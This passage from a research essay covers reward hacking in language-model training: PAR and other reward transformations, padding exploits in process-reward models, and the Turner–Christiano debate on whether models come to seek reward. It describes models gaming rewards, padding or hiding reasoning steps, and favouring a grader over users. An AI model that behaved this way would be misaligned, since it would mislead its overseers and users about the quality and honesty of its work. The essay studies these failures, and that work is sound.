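With the original reward, the reward model's score kept rising while the judged quality collapsed. When a user asked for slides on computer chips in aerospace, one model produced an almost meaningless string of technical terms. Three other baselines changed the reward model itself, so they are not equivalent to the original reward in any sense. One, which averages the weights of several reward models, reached 60.7 per cent, and the other two scored 0.

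#### Two rescalings with opposite results

The two rescaled rewards are the most relevant to policy-order equivalence. Both subtract a number from the original score and divide by a positive number, yet the model trained on one won 67 per cent of comparisons and the model trained on the other won almost none. The likely cause is the size of the rewards relative to the KL penalty, whose coefficient was only 0.005. The range from minimum to maximum is usually several times the standard deviation, so dividing by the range gives much smaller rewards, and the same penalty then has more effect on training.

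A separate test supports this explanation. When Fu and colleagues raised the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, the reward model's score fell and the win rate improved. By the earlier formula, this tenfold increase has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing all rewards by ten.

The comparison is still not a clean test of policy-order equivalence. The running statistics change during training, so neither rescaling is a fixed transformation. The discount factor was 0.999, so a constant added at the end of an output is discounted more in longer outputs. Reward size also affects the critic, the value network that PPO trains alongside the policy. A clean test would train many learners on a fixed proxy, a scaled copy and a shaped copy, keep every other setting the same, and count how often each learner used a known exploit.

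#### Why the sigmoid helps

Fu and colleagues give two explanations for PAR's results. The first is that very large rewards make it hard for the critic to learn, and its errors then lead to aggressive updates. They prove that when every reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². With their γ, this bound is a million, which is too loose to explain the stability. The critic's measured losses are better evidence, since they were much steadier with PAR than with the original reward.

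The other explanation is that high scores are less reliable. The sigmoid of the gap between two scores is also the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeller would prefer the first output. These estimates roughly tracked the judge's preferences up to about 0.8, but tracked them less closely above that. PAR gives the policy little extra reward for raising scores further into this region.

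Experiments with other curves suggest that the position of the steep part matters too. Sigmoid-like functions worked better when centred on the reference score, where training starts. A function that rose slowly at first and then steeply led to slow early progress and later to hacking. All these functions preserve the ranking of outputs, so the differences in training results come from the gaps between rewards.

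Further runs with another dataset and four base models help distinguish between the two explanations. With PPO, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero under the original reward, while training with PAR stayed stable. Qwen3-4B showed no clear hacking under either reward. The effect was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. This fits the first explanation, but GRPO also cancels part of the transformation by normalising rewards within each group.

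The critic cannot be the whole explanation. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, which has no critic, the win rate under the original reward fell from about 68 to 52 per cent as the reward model's score rose. With PAR, it fell only to about 62 per cent. For Qwen3-4B, however, also trained with GRPO, the original reward did slightly better than PAR (84 against 81 per cent).

PAR did little to raise the quality of the best checkpoint. It mainly helped by keeping quality high for longer, which gives developers more time to stop before hacking begins. When training continued for a second epoch, the win rate declined for the reward rescaled by its minimum and maximum but held up for PAR.

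#### An earlier transformation for combining rewards

The log-sigmoid in the table comes from Wang and colleagues' *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). It replaces each score r with log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the estimated 85th percentile of the reference scores. According to Fu and colleagues, its main purpose was to combine several rewards.

This function levels off for high scores but keeps falling for low ones, so a very good score on one measure cannot make up for a bad score on another. Suppose one answer is 6 above the reference for helpfulness and 3 below it for safety, while another is 1 above on both. The first answer has the higher total if the original gaps are added (3 against 2), but the second does if the transformed scores are added (−0.63 against −3.05). The transformation preserves the ranking of outputs under a single reward,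 but adding up several transformed rewards can change it.

In Fu and colleagues' test, which used only one reward, the log-sigmoid did far better than the original reward, but quality still fell with it as the reward model's score rose.

### Rewards for each step of reasoning

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes process reward models, which score every step of a reasoning model's solution instead of only the finished output. How a developer combines these scores into a reward determines whether the model can increase its reward by writing unnecessary steps.

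Suppose a solution has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. A padded version adds seven true but pointless steps, each with a score of 0.95. A third version skips the reasoning and states the answer in a single step with a score of 0.9. All three give the same final answer, so a reward for the answer alone would rank them equally. The table shows what different ways of combining the step scores add to that reward.

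| Way of combining the scores | Three steps | Padded | Single step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 2.6 | 9.25 | 0.9 |
| Changes in score, deducted at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortfalls below 0.85 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Adding up the scores strongly favours padding. If a correct answer earns only 1, a padded solution with a wrong answer outranks the three-step solution with the right one. The summed reward therefore ranks outputs differently from the reward for the answer alone, and it makes padding an exploit that the answer-only reward did not have.

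The reward in the second row adds each change in the score from one step to the next and subtracts the last score when the solution ends. If each score depends only on the text so far, this is potential-based shaping, as with the token rewards discussed earlier, and the whole reward is policy-order equivalent to the reward for the answer alone. The model then gets no extra reward for padding, but it can still exploit any weakness in the check of the final answer.

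The rewards in the last two rows are not equivalent to rewarding the answer alone. With a cap of 0.85, good steps earn nothing and bad ones lose reward, so padding can't help. Adding steps also can't raise the lowest score. But both rewards favour giving a single step, because a model that leaves out its weakest step no longer loses reward for it. This creates an incentive to hide reasoning, though a smaller one than the incentive to pad that these rewards remove.

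### Turner's argument and Christiano's reply

So far the learner has found exploits by trying them, but a more capable model may understand how its reward works and look for exploits deliberately. In that case, whether equivalent rewards would still lead to different rates of hacking depends on what training makes the model pursue.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that models trained with policy gradient will not usually pursue reward for its own sake. His example is an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever the AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to the action, such as a tendency to grab rubbish when it comes into view. The AI may later work out that the button triggers these updates, but no earlier update has strengthened a tendency to seek the button, so Turner sees no reason for the AI to seize it.

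Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the policy that collects the most reward. Turner replies that these theorems require the learner to explore in ways no real agent would, since an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Turner views a reward function as a schedule of reinforcement, not a statement of how good outcomes are. A footnote gives reward shaping as the most prominent counterexample to the belief that rewards represent final preferences. For example, a designer who rewards a robot for a step towards a door does not value the step in itself.

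Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed in the comments that trained policies may not purely optimise anything, but disputed the conclusion. Gradient descent favours policies that obtain a lot of reward. A model that understands the world well will tend to earn more by choosing actions because they should lead to reward than by simply trying to complete the task, so Christiano expects training to select for reward-seeking over time. In a later comment, Christiano wrote that incomplete exploration could plausibly prevent this only if the reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which is an extremely strong condition.

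Steve Byrnes, another commenter, answered that the order of events matters. In the first training examples, reward and task completion may correlate closely enough that a model adopts task completion as its goal. If it later understands its situation, it may avoid experiences that would change that goal. Lukas Finnveden thought this less plausible if small differences between reward and task completion keep appearing, because each difference favours a model that reasons about reward.

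The two positions lead to different predictions about equivalent rewards. If Turner is right, a potential that leads a learner to the honest goal first could have a lasting effect. The learner would form habits around that goal, and a capable one might then decline the exploit even after discovering it. The reward values would matter, even though the ranking is the same, because they determine which behaviour the updates strengthen first.

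On Christiano's view, the same potential should mainly delay reward hacking. Both rewards give the highest return to the same policies, so continued training should bring the learner to the exploit under either one. A model that deliberately aims for reward might also use an exploit it found by reasoning, without earlier rewards leading to it, in which case shaping would affect the rate of hacking less. Scaling the reward could still matter under a KL penalty, since it changes how far the optimal policy moves from its starting point.

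Training for longer could help to distinguish the two predictions. If the difference in hacking between equivalent rewards disappeared, that would favour Christiano, and if it persisted in learners that knew about the exploit, that would favour Turner. In the second epoch of Fu and colleagues' experiments, quality fell under one transformed reward and held up under another. This is only weak evidence, because two epochs is a short run and they did not test whether the models understood their reward.

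Evidence on whether training produces models that pursue reward is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) used synthetic documents to teach versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning that their grader favored one thing and some other authority, such as their users, favored another. Later versions sided more with the grader, as Christiano's argument would suggest. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test with checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

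The variety of training tasks may affect which outcome occurs. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to compare reasoning about reward with behaviours that earn reward without such reasoning. When the training tasks in this model are diverse enough, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first.
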